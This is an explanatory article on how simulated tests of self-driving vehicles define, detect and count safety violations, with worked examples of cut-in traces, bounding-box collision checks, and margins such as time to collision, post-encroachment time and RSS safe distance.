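# Safety violations and violation rates in simulated tests of self-driving vehicles

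## What a simulated driving test measures

A self-driving vehicle is a road vehicle in which software, called the driving system, takes over steering, braking and acceleration from a human driver. Developers test the driving system in simulation, on closed tracks and on public roads (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025, *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*). In simulation, a computer models the road, the traffic and the physics, and the driving system controls one simulated car, the ego vehicle. A large batch of these tests usually yields a violation rate, which is the share of runs in which the ego vehicle behaved unsafely under a stated rule.

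Simulation accounts for more than 80 percent of all self-driving vehicle testing, according to an industry report cited in *LMM-enhanced Safety-Critical Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2024), and *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes it as the industry's de facto choice before road trials. The main reason is that crashes are rare. Demonstrating safety through road driving would take millions or even billions of miles, according to *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025), and most companies balk at the cost and the danger. In a simulator, a tester can create a dangerous situation on demand, without hurting anyone, and repeat it with later versions of the software. Simulation does lose some realism, and new United Nations rules on automated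 driving require manufacturers to ensure that their virtual testing tools meet credibility criteria (UN News, 2026).

### From a scenario to a test case

A scenario is a traffic situation that unfolds over time, with a road, other road users and a goal for the ego vehicle. A common example on motorways is a cut-in, in which a slower car from the next lane moves in ahead of the ego vehicle. The ego vehicle's goal in this scenario is to carry on along the motorway.

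A verbal description is enough for a discussion among engineers but a simulator needs numbers. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, proposed a way of getting from one to the other that much of the field has since adopted. Their logical scenario describes the situation through parameters, each with a range of values. A concrete scenario picks one value from every range. In the notation of *On-Demand Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems* (2025), a logical scenario pairs each parameter ψᵢ with an interval [aᵢ, bᵢ], and a concrete scenario pairs it with a single number xᵢ inside that interval. A concrete scenario that is ready to simulate is a test case. For the cut-in, with illustrative numbers:

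| Parameter | Range in the logical scenario | Value in the test case |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the ego vehicle at the start | 20 to 35 m/s | 30 m/s |
| Speed of the other car | 10 to 30 m/s | 20 m/s |
| Gap between the cars at the start | 5 to 60 m | 40 m |
| Sideways speed of the other car | 0.5 to 2 m/s | 1 m/s |

These parameters resemble the ones in UN Regulation 157, the 2021 regulation on automated lane keeping. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2024) describes the regulation's cut-in scenario, in which a car holds a constant forward speed and crosses a 3.5-metre lane at a constant sideways speed. Because the ranges are continuous, one logical scenario contains infinitely many test cases, and somebody has to choose among them. Menzel and colleagues allow the ranges to carry conditions (for example, the other car must be slower than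 the ego vehicle) and probability distributions. The distributions matter when considering how often each combination of values occurs in real traffic, which is called the operational distribution.

Any choice of parameters also excludes some events. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) reconstructs a recorded cut-in ahead of an automated vehicle in which the gap shrank from 12 metres to 5 in two and a half seconds. The other car was the faster one when it began to change lanes, and the danger arose when it braked sharply after entering the lane. No setting of the four parameters above can reproduce this event, because the other car's speed stays constant in every setting.

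The test case does not fix the behaviour of the ego vehicle, so, as *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) explains, its outcome is unknown until the test is run. The other car may end up safely ahead, or behind if it moves across too slowly. It may also strike the ego vehicle's side, or the ego vehicle may run into its rear. Test cases vary in how much of the other traffic they fix. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) observes that the standard definition of a concrete scenario does not settle whether it specifies only the starting conditions or a whole sequence of events, which leaves the choice to each tool's developers. In *Drivora* (Cheng, Briand and Zhou, 2026), a test infrastructure built on the widely used CARLA simulator, the scenario files give the ego vehicle only a start, a destination and a start time, but give every other vehicle and pedestrian a predefined path. The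 files also set the map, the weather and the timing of the traffic lights.

### The closed loop

A run is one execution of a test case, and it advances in small time steps. *AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which presents a testbed that rebuilds recorded street scenes in three dimensions, describes each step. The simulator starts from the current scene, meaning the positions and poses of everyone on the road. It renders the camera images and lidar sweep that the ego vehicle's sensors would pick up (lidar is a laser scanner that measures distances). The driving system receives these data and returns a planned path. The simulated ego vehicle moves along that path and the other road users respond to its new position, which produces the next scene.

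This is closed-loop simulation. *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (Steimle, Menzel and Maurer, 2021) defines a simulation as closed-loop if the driving system's output influences the next scene, and open-loop if it doesn't.

The design of the driving system determines how much of the loop a simulator must supply. Song and colleagues distinguish modular systems from end-to-end ones. In a modular system, sensing collects raw data, perception identifies objects, planning chooses a path, and control turns the path into steering and braking. An end-to-end system uses a single learned model to turn sensor data into driving output, although *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that many recent ones keep structured intermediate stages inside. With a modular system, a tester can skip the rendering and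 give the planning module the true positions of other cars. This saves computation, but the test cannot reveal perception failures.

Now run the test case. The ego vehicle approaches at 30 m/s, the other car drifts across at 20 m/s, and the gap closes by 10 metres every second. Suppose the driving system begins to brake only at 3 seconds, when the other car is almost fully in the lane, and brakes at 6 m/s². The simulator records positions, speeds and events with a time stamp at every step, and that record is the trace. Reduced to a few rows, it looks like this:

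| Time | Gap | Closing speed | Time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 40 m | 10 m/s | 4.0 s |
| 2 s | 20 m | 10 m/s | 2.0 s |
| 3 s (braking begins) | 10 m | 10 m/s | 1.0 s |
| 3.5 s | 5.75 m | 7 m/s | 0.82 s |
| 4 s | 3 m | 4 m/s | 0.75 s |
| 4.7 s | 1.7 m | 0 m/s | none |

Time to collision is the time until the two cars would touch if both kept their current motion. In this simple case, it is the gap divided by the closing speed. The ego vehicle needs 8.3 metres to lose its excess speed and has 10, so it avoids a collision by 1.7 metres. If it had started braking at 1 second, the gap would never have fallen below 21 metres. If it had started at 3.5 seconds, it would have had only 5 metres left and would have hit the other car.

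Replaying recorded data cannot produce such a trace. In an open-loop test, the driving system receives sensor data recorded by a real car, and the tester compares the system's planned path with the path the human driver took. If the system plans to brake at 3 seconds, the next image still comes from the recorded car, so the test cannot show whether it would have braked in time. Guan and colleagues add that open-loop tests often penalise a safe path for differing from the human's, and that they cover only situations an expert driver got into. In a closed-loop test, the system also faces situations created by its own small errors. But closed-loop results depend on the simulated physics, the low-level controller and chance events in the traffic.

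Some tests combine simulation with recorded traffic. *DriveE2E* (2025) simulates the ego vehicle but moves all other traffic along recorded tracks. The traffic is then authentic but doesn't react to the ego vehicle. If the ego vehicle brakes harder than the original car did, a recorded car behind it will keep its speed and drive into it. Li and colleagues let each vehicle follow its recorded track until something blocks it, and then a car-following model makes it brake.

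Closing the loop can also alter the test. *Toward a Full-Stack Co-Simulation Platform for Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) took a recorded cut-in and ran it with Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. The gap at the start of the manoeuvre was 7 metres in the recording but about 36 in the simulation, because Apollo detected the other car and slowed down. That was good driving, but it made the cut-in far milder, so the run gives little evidence of how Apollo would handle the tighter one. To test the tighter cut-in, a tester has to tie the other car's manoeuvre to the ego vehicle's position instead of to a set time.

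### From a trace to a violation rate

To decide whether a recorded trace is safe, the tester applies a rule called a violation criterion. Steimle and colleagues divide such a rule into a quantity computed from the trace, a threshold or scale for judging that quantity, and the period during which the rule applies. They count the rule as part of the test case, but it is more convenient to keep the two separate because the same run can pass under one rule and fail under another.

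De Gelder and Op den Camp's worked example uses three criteria side by side: the ego vehicle must not collide; time to collision must stay above 1 second; and the brake threat number, which expresses how hard it would be to avoid a collision by braking, must stay below 0.8. For each criterion, R(S) = 1 if the simulation of scenario S ends in failure and R(S) = 0 if it ends in a pass. The run above has R = 0 under the first criterion because there was no collision, but R = 1 under the second because its time to collision dropped to 0.75 seconds.

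Repeat this over many runs and the violation rate follows. If n runs contain k violations, the rate is

k / n = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) / n.

If 30 of 1,000 cut-in runs drawn from the logical scenario end in a violation, the violation rate is 3 percent. The example run is one of the 1,000, and whether it adds one to the violation count k depends on the criterion.

A violation rate means little unless its denominator is stated. Many simulators and driving systems have random elements, so testers often run the same test case several times. Suppose the 1,000 runs were 100 test cases with ten runs each. The 30 violations could come from three test cases that fail every time, or from 30 test cases that each fail once in ten runs. The rate per run is 3 percent in both situations, but the share of test cases with at least one violation is 3 percent in the first and 30 percent in the second, and an engineer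 would look for the fault differently in each. Zhao and colleagues also warn against confusing a probability of failure, which lies between 0 and 1, with a rate in the strict sense, such as failures per mile, which has no upper limit because one mile can contain several failures. People commonly use "violation rate" for both.

### What "generalisability" can mean

People usually want to know whether the result generalises beyond the thousand simulated cut-ins, which could mean any of three questions with different answers.

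One question is whether the driving system can cope with scenarios unlike those in its training data. Guan and colleagues describe how systems that learn by imitating human drivers can fail to do so. Once such a system strays from what the humans did, it can enter states that are rare in the training data, where its errors compound until it leaves the route or hits something. A system trained on cut-ins by ordinary cars might also brake late when a car towing a boat cuts in. To check for such failures, a tester has to know what the training data contained and deliberately choose scenarios that differ from it.

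Another question is whether a measured rate applies beyond the runs that produced it. A rate of 3 percent may or may not hold for cut-ins outside the test set. This is a sampling problem, and it would arise even for a driving system with no learned parts. Zhao and colleagues argue that the risk remaining after extensive scenario testing is unknown even if the tests satisfy some criterion of full coverage, because coverage measures which parts of the parameter space the tests have exercised and does not translate into a probability of a crash. The two questions are separate, since a tester who has sampled unfamiliar scenarios well can know the system's violation rate precisely even if the system handles those scenarios badly.

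How hard a test case is depends on the driving system as well as the case itself. In the worked example, the same four numbers led to a comfortable gap, a near miss or a crash depending on when the ego vehicle braked. De Gelder and Op den Camp run their cut-ins with four different driver models for this reason. Two of the models brake hard once time to collision falls below a threshold, while another brakes gently as soon as either of two safety measures rises above zero. *LMM-enhanced Safety-Critical Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving System Testing* starts from the same observation, noting that traffic that human drivers passed through without an accident can still cause a driving system to commit violations. A collection of hard cases found with one system may therefore be easy for another.

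Robustness is a different property from any of these. A driving system is robust if its behaviour stays stable under small changes, such as a gap of 39 metres instead of 40, or slightly more noise in a camera image. Generalisation in the first sense concerns changes of kind, like the boat trailer. Verdicts can mislead a tester about robustness. If the system in the example always brakes at 3 seconds, it avoids a crash with 70 centimetres to spare when the initial gap is 39 metres, and crashes when the gap is 38. The verdict changes although the system behaves the same way both times, so the system is robust even though it always brakes too late. A system is not robust if it brakes at 1 second for a gap of 40 metres but at 3.5 seconds for a gap of 39.5, because its perception module briefly lost the other car. A tester would see this most easily by comparing the two traces.

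## Detecting collisions and other unsafe events

Nearly every violation criterion includes collisions, and a collision has a simple formal definition. Take the outline of the ego vehicle and the outline of every other object at each time step of the trace. If the ego vehicle's outline overlaps another one at any step, the run contains a collision. Cheng, Zhou and Xie (2023), in *BehAVExplor*, a tool that searches for failures in Apollo, express the rule as a minimum distance:

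D = min d(B₀(t), Bₖ(t)) over all vehicles k and all time steps t, with a collision if D = 0.

B₀(t) is the bounding box that encloses the ego vehicle at step t, Bₖ(t) is the bounding box of vehicle k, and d is the shortest distance between the two boxes. Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) present *EvoEye*, a system that learns to predict collisions a few seconds ahead. They mark each frame of a run with 1 if the ego vehicle is in a collision and 0 if not. A run is unsafe if any frame is marked 1, and the first such frame gives the time of the collision.

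### Testing two rectangles for overlap

Seen from above, a car is roughly a rectangle, so the computer has to check whether two rectangles at different angles overlap. The standard method is the separating axis test. Two rectangles are apart exactly when a straight line fits between them, and if any line fits, so does one parallel to a side of one of the rectangles. Each rectangle has two side directions, so there are four directions to check. Checking only whether a corner of one rectangle lies inside the other would miss some collisions, because two long rectangles can cross like a plus sign with every corner outside.

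For each direction, the program projects both rectangles onto an axis at right angles to it, much as a lamp casts shadows on a wall. Call the axis n (a vector of length 1). A rectangle with half-length a along its direction u, and half-width b along its direction v, casts a shadow that reaches

r = a·|u·n| + b·|v·n|

to either side of its centre. If d is the vector from one centre to the other, the shadows are apart when |d·n| > r₀ + rₖ. A gap on one axis proves that the rectangles are apart. If the shadows overlap on all four axes, the rectangles overlap too.

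Suppose the ego vehicle and another car are both 4.6 metres long and 1.8 metres wide. The other car is cutting in from the left, turned 20 degrees towards the ego vehicle's lane. Its centre is 4.2 metres ahead of the ego vehicle's centre and 1.6 metres to the left.

| Axis | Distance between centres | r₀ + rₖ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ego vehicle | 4.20 m | 4.77 m | Shadows overlap |
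| Across the ego vehicle | 1.60 m | 2.53 m | Shadows overlap |
| Along the other car | 3.40 m | 4.77 m | Shadows overlap |
| Across the other car | 2.94 m | 2.53 m | Gap of 0.41 m |

The cars are 41 centimetres apart, but a program that checked only the ego vehicle's two axes would have wrongly recorded a collision. If the other car were half a metre further to the right, the last distance would fall to 2.47 metres, so the projections would overlap on every axis and the run would have a collision.

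### Contact events from the physics engine

Many testers rely on the simulator to detect collisions instead of checking for overlapping bounding boxes themselves. The simulator's physics engine gives each object a collision shape, or collider, and calculates the forces when two colliders meet. CARLA's *Sensors reference* describes a collision detector that a tester attaches to a vehicle. It registers an event each time the vehicle hits something, and one simulation step can produce several events. The detector also covers buildings and bushes, for which the server creates stand-in objects, whereas a box test covers only the objects whose boxes the tester has listed.

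The accuracy of a contact event depends on the collider, the shape that represents a vehicle's boundaries. CARLA's *Generate detailed colliders* explains how to make these boundaries more accurate, either for the physics or for the simulated lidar alone. With the lidar-only option, the lidar may detect a wing mirror that other cars can pass through. Bounding boxes can also misrepresent a vehicle's shape. A mirror or a roof ladder may stick out of the box, while the box's square corners include empty space around the car's rounded ones. A flat rectangle also ignores height, so a car on a bridge appears to crash into one passing beneath it. A single rectangle also cannot fit a lorry and trailer in mid-turn. Foretellix, which sells testing software, treats the lorry and the trailer as parts of a compound object and records which part was hit.

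A test can also miss contact that starts and ends between time steps. A car 4.6 metres long that passes through a pedestrian half a metre deep at 30 m/s overlaps with them for 0.17 seconds. Checking every 0.05 seconds would catch this, but checking every 0.25 seconds could miss it. Frequent checks take more computing time. *AV-FUZZER* (Li, Li and colleagues), another tool for finding failures in Apollo, computed its safety measure only four times a second because each measurement paused the simulation. A separate watchdog detected collisions. Even 20 checks a second can miss a car's corner clipping another car for 0.03 seconds. A tester can shorten the step or check the area that each outline sweeps between steps.

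Physics-based detectors have bugs as well. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *ICSFuzz*, searched for collisions that CARLA's detector had failed to report. They compared its output with the overlap of three-dimensional bounding boxes, and flagged every run in which the boxes overlapped by more than a threshold but the detector reported nothing. In one such run, the corner of a car hits the rear wheel of a bicycle and knocks it over, but neither vehicle's detector reports the collision. In an almost identical run, the detector works. CARLA's developers confirmed all the cases. The security company Tenable's *CVE 2024 33903* entry lists the fault in CARLA versions through 0.9.15.2, in some situations involving pedestrians or bicycles.

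These misses are rare in ordinary testing. When Fu and colleagues ran an earlier search tool, DriveFuzz, fewer than 0.03 percent of the collisions it found were of this kind, so they would barely change an overall violation rate. They matter more in a test set about cyclists. Running both checks takes little effort, and somebody should watch any run where they disagree.

Some simulators leave larger gaps in collision detection by design. SUMO, a traffic simulator that moves vehicles along lanes, checks for overlapping vehicles within a junction only if the user turns the check on, and never at "unregulated" junctions. It can also register a collision before vehicles touch, unless a setting called the minimum-gap factor is zero.

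Finally, two objects may already overlap when the run begins, because the program that generated the test case placed them badly. Both methods can then record a collision that the driving system had no chance to prevent. Testers can avoid this by checking the starting positions and discarding such test cases. Li and colleagues' AV-Fuzzer requires every vehicle to start in a safe state. *Generating Critical Scenarios for Testing Automated Driving Systems* (2024) also excludes later collisions with a pedestrian or vehicle that suddenly appears inside the ego vehicle's safety zone.

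### Counting contacts

The number of collisions in a run depends partly on whether the run ends at the first contact. EvoEye ends the run at that point. In SUMO, the following vehicle by default jumps to the next stretch of its route and drives on, although the user can choose to remove both vehicles or log a warning instead. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the rules of a public benchmark that ranks driving systems on long routes, lists the events that stop a run, such as straying more than 30 metres from the route, but does not include collisions.

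If a run continues after a crash, the crash can lead to further violations. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) describes a driving model that often kept accelerating after a collision and hit more things, because its training data contained only successful drives, with no examples of what to do after a crash. This can even raise its benchmark result, since a car that pushes its way out of the wreck may still finish the route. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) attributes most timeouts, blocked vehicles and off-road driving on the leaderboard's routes to earlier collisions. One late braking decision may therefore be recorded as four or five violations. This can raise a rate per kilometre several-fold, but it doesn't affect a rate per run, because a run with five violations counts once.

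Scraping along one car can also set off many contact events, so the tester needs a rule for merging them. *Generating Critical Scenarios for Testing Automated Driving Systems* counts only the first of a series of contacts with the same obstacle at the same place. CARLA's rule has changed over time, according to the release notes for ScenarioRunner, its program for executing scenarios. Version 0.9.7 made the collision criterion, CollisionTest, ignore repeated "micro-collisions" with one object. Version 0.9.9 fixed a bug that had split one long push into several hits. Version 0.9.10 fixed the opposite error, ignoring multiple collisions with scene objects, and let testers restrict the count to one object or one type of object. The same trace could therefore give a different number of collisions after an update, so anyone comparing collision counts from different years should check the ScenarioRunner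 version.

Excluding collisions in which another road user hits the stationary ego vehicle seems fair, and it is easy to program because the trace contains the ego vehicle's speed at the moment of contact. But this rule may remove only a small share of the collisions that are not the ego vehicle's fault. In AETHER, Li and colleagues examined 200 collisions between vehicles in replayed traffic that they did not attribute to the ego vehicle. Of these, 98 percent were rear-end collisions, but the ego vehicle was stationary in only 10 percent. Excluding the other 180 or so would require a rule for determining fault.

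### Lines, lights, speed and standstill

Tests detect most of the other events by comparing the ego vehicle's position with the map. The difficulty in detecting road departures is deciding how much to tolerate, since a wheel brushing the kerb hardly counts as one. CARLA's *Driving Benchmark Performance Metrics* describes an early benchmark that counted a departure only if the area of the car outside the road exceeded a threshold. ScenarioRunner has one test that fails the car only after a set time on the sidewalk, and another that returns the percentage of the route driven outside the lane.

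For solid lines, Cheng and colleagues' BehAVExplor reuses its collision formula. It computes the shortest distance between the ego vehicle's box and any illegal line, such as a double yellow line or a kerb, and counts a distance of zero as a violation. This is strict, because the box can touch a line while the tyres are still inside it. *From Particles to Perils* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which presents a testing tool called PToP, counts a violation only when the ego vehicle crosses the marking. Neither rule makes an exception for a vehicle that crosses the line to avoid a child.

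Whether a car has run a red light depends on the state of the signal when the car passes the stop line. A car that enters on amber and is still in the junction when the light turns red has not committed a violation. The violation also requires a map with working traffic lights. Liang and colleagues tested Apollo on four CARLA maps, but two of them had no traffic lights in the version made for Apollo, so Apollo could not run a red light on those two.

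Many criteria omit speeding, even though it seems the easiest event to define: the ego vehicle exceeds the local speed limit by more than a set tolerance and for longer than a set time. The CARLA leaderboard, for example, penalises a car for driving more slowly than surrounding traffic but not for exceeding the limit, so a driving system that does 70 km/h in a 50 km/h zone can finish with no recorded violations if it hits nothing.

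Deciding when standing still is a violation takes the most judgement, because a stationary car may be broken, over-cautious or waiting its turn. Liang and colleagues count a violation when the ego vehicle stays motionless for more than 15 seconds although a feasible path exists along its route. The path condition excuses a car stuck behind a barrier, but someone still has to decide whether a path is feasible if it crosses a solid line or passes 40 centimetres from a parked van. CARLA's leaderboard avoids this judgement by using a much longer time limit. After 180 seconds without any action, the driving system is classed as blocked and the run ends.

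### Is an unfinished route unsafe?

Cheng and colleagues list three "essential safety specifications" in BehAVExplor: avoiding collisions, keeping off illegal lines and reaching the destination. A run passes only if the ego vehicle ends within 1 metre of its goal. *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (Wan, Huai and colleagues, 2024) instead classifies a missed destination as a driving-mission violation, separate from safety violations and traffic-rule violations.

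Checking whether a car finishes its route is useful because a driving system that never leaves its parking space has a collision rate of zero, and would rank above any system that sometimes collides if collisions were the only criterion. Stopping can also be dangerous, for instance in the middle lane of a motorway. But a car that stops at the kerb 3 metres short of its goal has endangered nobody, and BehAVExplor's rule adds as much to the violation count for that stop as for hitting a van. Wan and colleagues' separation of unfinished routes from safety violations is better for measuring safety with a violation rate. The tester can report unfinished routes next to the rate, and count a stop as unsafe if its location makes it dangerous.

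### How testing tools differ

Testers choose the rules for judging a run, partly because common file formats leave them out. According to CARLA's *OpenSCENARIO Support*, version 1.0 of OpenSCENARIO, a standard format for describing scenarios, does not define evaluation criteria. CARLA's users add them through a workaround. Two teams can therefore use the same scenario file but judge the runs by different rules.

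The narrowest criteria count only collisions. *Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) uses language models to generate dangerous traffic, and a run fails if it ends in a collision. AV-Fuzzer counts a crash as a violation only if the ego vehicle failed to keep a safe distance from the car ahead or failed to yield to a vehicle with the right of way.

| Tool or benchmark | Contact | Lines and road edge | Signals | Standstill and route |
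|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV-Fuzzer, Li and colleagues | Crash after failing to keep a safe distance or to yield | None | None | None |
| BehAVExplor, Cheng and colleagues | Zero distance to another vehicle | Touching an illegal line | None | Ending more than 1 m from the destination |
| Leaderboard 2.1, CARLA | Pedestrians, vehicles and static objects | Share of the route driven off-road | Red lights and stop signs | Blocked for 180 s; route completion measured separately |
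| PToP, Liang and colleagues | Collision with another vehicle | Crossing a solid marking | Red lights | Motionless for over 15 s despite a feasible path |
| Teach-to-Crash, Ghazal and colleagues | Any collision | None | None | None |

PToP simulates cars, bicycles and pedestrians, but its written definition of a collision mentions only "another vehicle". Read literally, that definition would exclude cases where the ego vehicle hits a pedestrian.

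Reported violation rates depend on which events each study counts. Liang and colleagues report violations in 18 to 38 percent of test cases, depending on the map and the driving system, but they count crossed lines and long waits as well as collisions. Ghazal and colleagues count only collisions and report them in about 91 percent of test cases. To compare PToP with an older tool called TARGET, Liang and colleagues standardised the definitions and kept only the events that both tools covered: collisions, lane departures and motionless vehicles.

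An invented trace shows how much the counts can differ. The ego vehicle drives through a town on a road with two lanes in each direction and a double yellow line between opposing traffic.

| Time | What the trace contains |
|---|---|
| 12 s | The ego vehicle swings left around a cyclist, 30 cm from the handlebar, and its left wheels cross the double yellow line |
| 30 s | It passes a stop line 0.4 s after the signal has turned red |
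| 41 to 60 s | It stands behind a parked van for 19 s, although the lane to its right is empty |
| 75 s | It stops 0.4 m from its destination, having touched nothing |

Teach-to-Crash's rule gives this run no violations, because there was no collision. BehAVExplor's three specifications give it one, for the yellow line. The car reached its destination, and the specifications don't cover the red light or the wait. PToP's definition gives it three, for the yellow line, the red light and the 19 seconds of standing still. The run would still count only once in PToP's violation rate, which Liang and colleagues define as the share of test cases with a violation.

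None of the three criteria counts the moment when the car is 30 centimetres from the cyclist, which many people would consider the worst moment of the drive. Wan and colleagues' safety rule could count it, because it requires the distance between the ego vehicle's box and every other object's box to stay above a constant c. If c is half a metre, the pass at 12 seconds is a violation. Autoware Foundation's *Collision Detector*, part of an open-source driving system, works in a similar way on board the car, but its default distance is 15 centimetres, so at that setting it would not count the pass either.

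## Measuring how close a run came to a violation

Under Wan and colleagues' distance rule, the close pass by the cyclist is recorded only as a violation or not, and the 30 centimetres is not recorded. A safety margin keeps that number. It measures how far a run stayed from breaking a criterion, and is negative if the run broke it. Testers build margins from several measures, and each relies on an assumption about what makes traffic dangerous.

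### Minimum distance

To get the simplest margin, take D, the minimum distance in BehAVExplor's collision formula, include every object as well as vehicles, and subtract the distance c that the rule requires:

margin = D − c.

When c is 0.5 metres, the pass by the cyclist has a margin of 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 metres. In the cut-in run from the first section, the ego vehicle braked late and ended up 1.7 metres behind the other car, so the margin is 1.7 − 0.5 = +1.2 metres.

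This measure needs no prediction, because the trace already contains every distance. But it accounts only for distance, and danger also depends on speed. The car that scores +1.2 metres is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) less than two metres behind another, while a car that creeps past a pillar in a car park with 30 centimetres to spare scores −0.2 metres, although it has done nothing wrong. No single value of c fixes this, because at 2 metres almost any car driving down a street of parked vehicles would violate the rule, and at 30 centimetres a tailgater on the motorway would satisfy it.

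### Time to collision

Time to collision brings in speed. According to *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026), it is still the most widely used measure of its kind, more than fifty years after Hayward introduced it in 1972. Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2021), in *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving*, a review of such measures, define it for any two road users and any model of how they will move:

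TTC(t) = the smallest s ≥ 0 at which the distance between them at time t + s is zero, or infinity if there is no such s.

For one car following another at steady speed, this is the gap divided by the closing speed, as in the cut-in trace.

Because time to collision assumes steady motion, it can miss danger when the cars' speeds match. The last row of the cut-in trace has no time to collision because both cars are doing 20 m/s, yet the gap is only 1.7 metres and light braking by the other car would cause a crash. *Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2018) gives an extreme example in which the rear car does 10 m/s and the front car 9.99 m/s. An emergency braking system that acts when the time to collision falls to 2 seconds would not brake until the gap shrank to 2 centimetres, so it would treat driving 3 centimetres behind another car at 36 km/h as safe.

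*A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023) describes a modified version that instead assumes both cars keep their current acceleration. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, 15 metres apart, and the front car starts braking at 6 m/s². At that instant, the original measure is still infinite, while the modified one is 2.2 seconds. The modified measure still gives no warning before the front car brakes.

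Many programs treat each road user as a single point. Two points rarely reach the same place at exactly the same moment, so the time to collision at a junction often comes out as infinite, as Westhofen and colleagues explain. Suppose an ego vehicle 4.6 metres long drives at 10 m/s and a cyclist approaches from the right at 5 m/s. The centre of the car will reach the crossing point in 3.0 seconds and the centre of the bicycle in 3.2. The points never meet, so the result is infinity, but the car needs almost half a second to clear the crossing point, so the cyclist will ride into its side. Using full outlines instead of points corrects this case. *Two-dimensional time-to-collision measures for articulated vehicles* (2025) goes further, with measures meant to predict sideswipes as well as rear-end collisions.

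Other shortcuts make the opposite error and give a time to collision for road users who are going to miss each other. Some programs divide the straight-line distance between two road users by the rate at which it is shrinking, which gives a finite number whenever they are getting closer. Suppose the cyclist's path meets the car's at 30 degrees, she is 5.8 metres away, and the distance is shrinking by 5.1 metres per second. The shortcut gives about 1.1 seconds, although at constant speeds she will pass more than a metre behind the rear bumper. Chandra Shekar and Arab (2025), in *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, found that time to collision often fell below their limit of 1.2 seconds when a cyclist crossed at an acute angle, even in runs without a collision. Some of those runs were presumably real near misses in which braking prevented a collision. Chandra Shekar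 and Arab suggest that the limit may need to vary with the geometry.

### Post-encroachment time

Now let the cyclist cross slightly earlier. Her back wheel leaves the patch of road that both paths share at 6.0 seconds, and the car's front bumper enters it at 6.4 seconds. If neither changes speed, the time to collision is infinite at every step, even with full outlines, because the two never touch. Most people would still call this a near miss. Post-encroachment time captures it:

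PET = (time when the later road user enters the shared area) − (time when the earlier one leaves it).

Here it is 6.4 − 6.0 = 0.4 seconds, or 4 metres at the car's speed.

Testers calculate post-encroachment time from the finished trace, so they don't have to assume anything about future motion. They do have to assume that the danger lies in the timing of the two passages, because the measure doesn't account for how hard the vehicle braked. Suppose the ego vehicle notices the cyclist late, brakes as hard as it can, stops half a metre from the shared area and waits. If it moves on two seconds after she has left, the post-encroachment time is over 2 seconds, the same as if it had slowed down early and entered at the same moment. If it never moves on, the post-encroachment time is undefined. Testers also cannot use this measure for the cut-in, because car-following has no crossing point.

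Westhofen and colleagues also describe the distance of closest encounter, a predictive measure that suits crossings. It is the smallest distance there would be between the two road users if they moved as the motion model predicts. For the cyclist who crossed ahead of the car, it is 1.8 metres. Because the measure is predictive, a program can use it to flag the encounter before it happens.

### The safe distance in RSS

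Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, is a mathematical model of careful driving from the company Mobileye. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed it as a standard that every self-driving car should meet. Time to collision extrapolates what the car in front is doing now, whereas RSS asks whether the car behind could still stop if the car in front braked hard. The calculation assumes that the rear car accelerates throughout its response time, which is the worst it could do, and only then brakes. *Critical concrete scenario generation using scenario-based falsification* (2022) gives the resulting safe distance in closed form:

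d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)² / (2·b_r) − v_f² / (2·b_f),

or zero if the result is negative. The speeds of the rear and front cars are v_r and v_f. The other symbols, as *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) explains them, are the rear car's longest response time ρ, its maximum acceleration a, its maximum comfortable braking b_r and the front car's maximum emergency braking b_f. The margin is the actual gap minus d_min.

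If two cars both drive at 30 m/s, with ρ = 1 s, a = 2 m/s², b_r = 4 m/s² and b_f = 8 m/s², the rear car covers 31 metres before it starts to brake. It is then travelling at 32 m/s and needs another 128 metres to stop. The front car stops in 56 metres, so the safe distance is 31 + 128 − 56 = 103 metres. The table repeats the calculation for other situations and for a more permissive set of values, in which the rear car responds within 0.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s².

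| Situation | Actual gap | Safe distance, cautious values | Safe distance, permissive values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cars at 30 m/s | 50 m | 103 m | 39 m |
| Rear car at 10 m/s, front car at 9.99 m/s | 0.03 m | 23 m | 9 m |
| Cut-in run when braking begins, 30 and 20 m/s | 10 m | 134 m | 70 m |
| Cut-in run at the end, both at 20 m/s | 1.7 m | 57 m | 22 m |

RSS catches both cases in which time to collision fails, whichever values the tester picks. In the first row, a gap of 50 metres at motorway speed is a breach under the cautious values but safe under the permissive ones, so the tester's choice changes the violation rate. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) describes these parameters as a balance between safety and usefulness, which people can tune to what a society expects of its drivers.

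*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves formally that a rear car that responds as RSS requires will not hit the car in front, provided the model's assumptions about braking hold. Those assumptions can fail on real roads. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) notes that the safe following distance on an icy hill differs greatly from the one on flat, dry pavement. If the tester keeps the dry-road values for a simulated winter, the margin can be positive even when the car is too close to stop in time. Using the worst-case values everywhere would require a gap so long that nobody would want the car.

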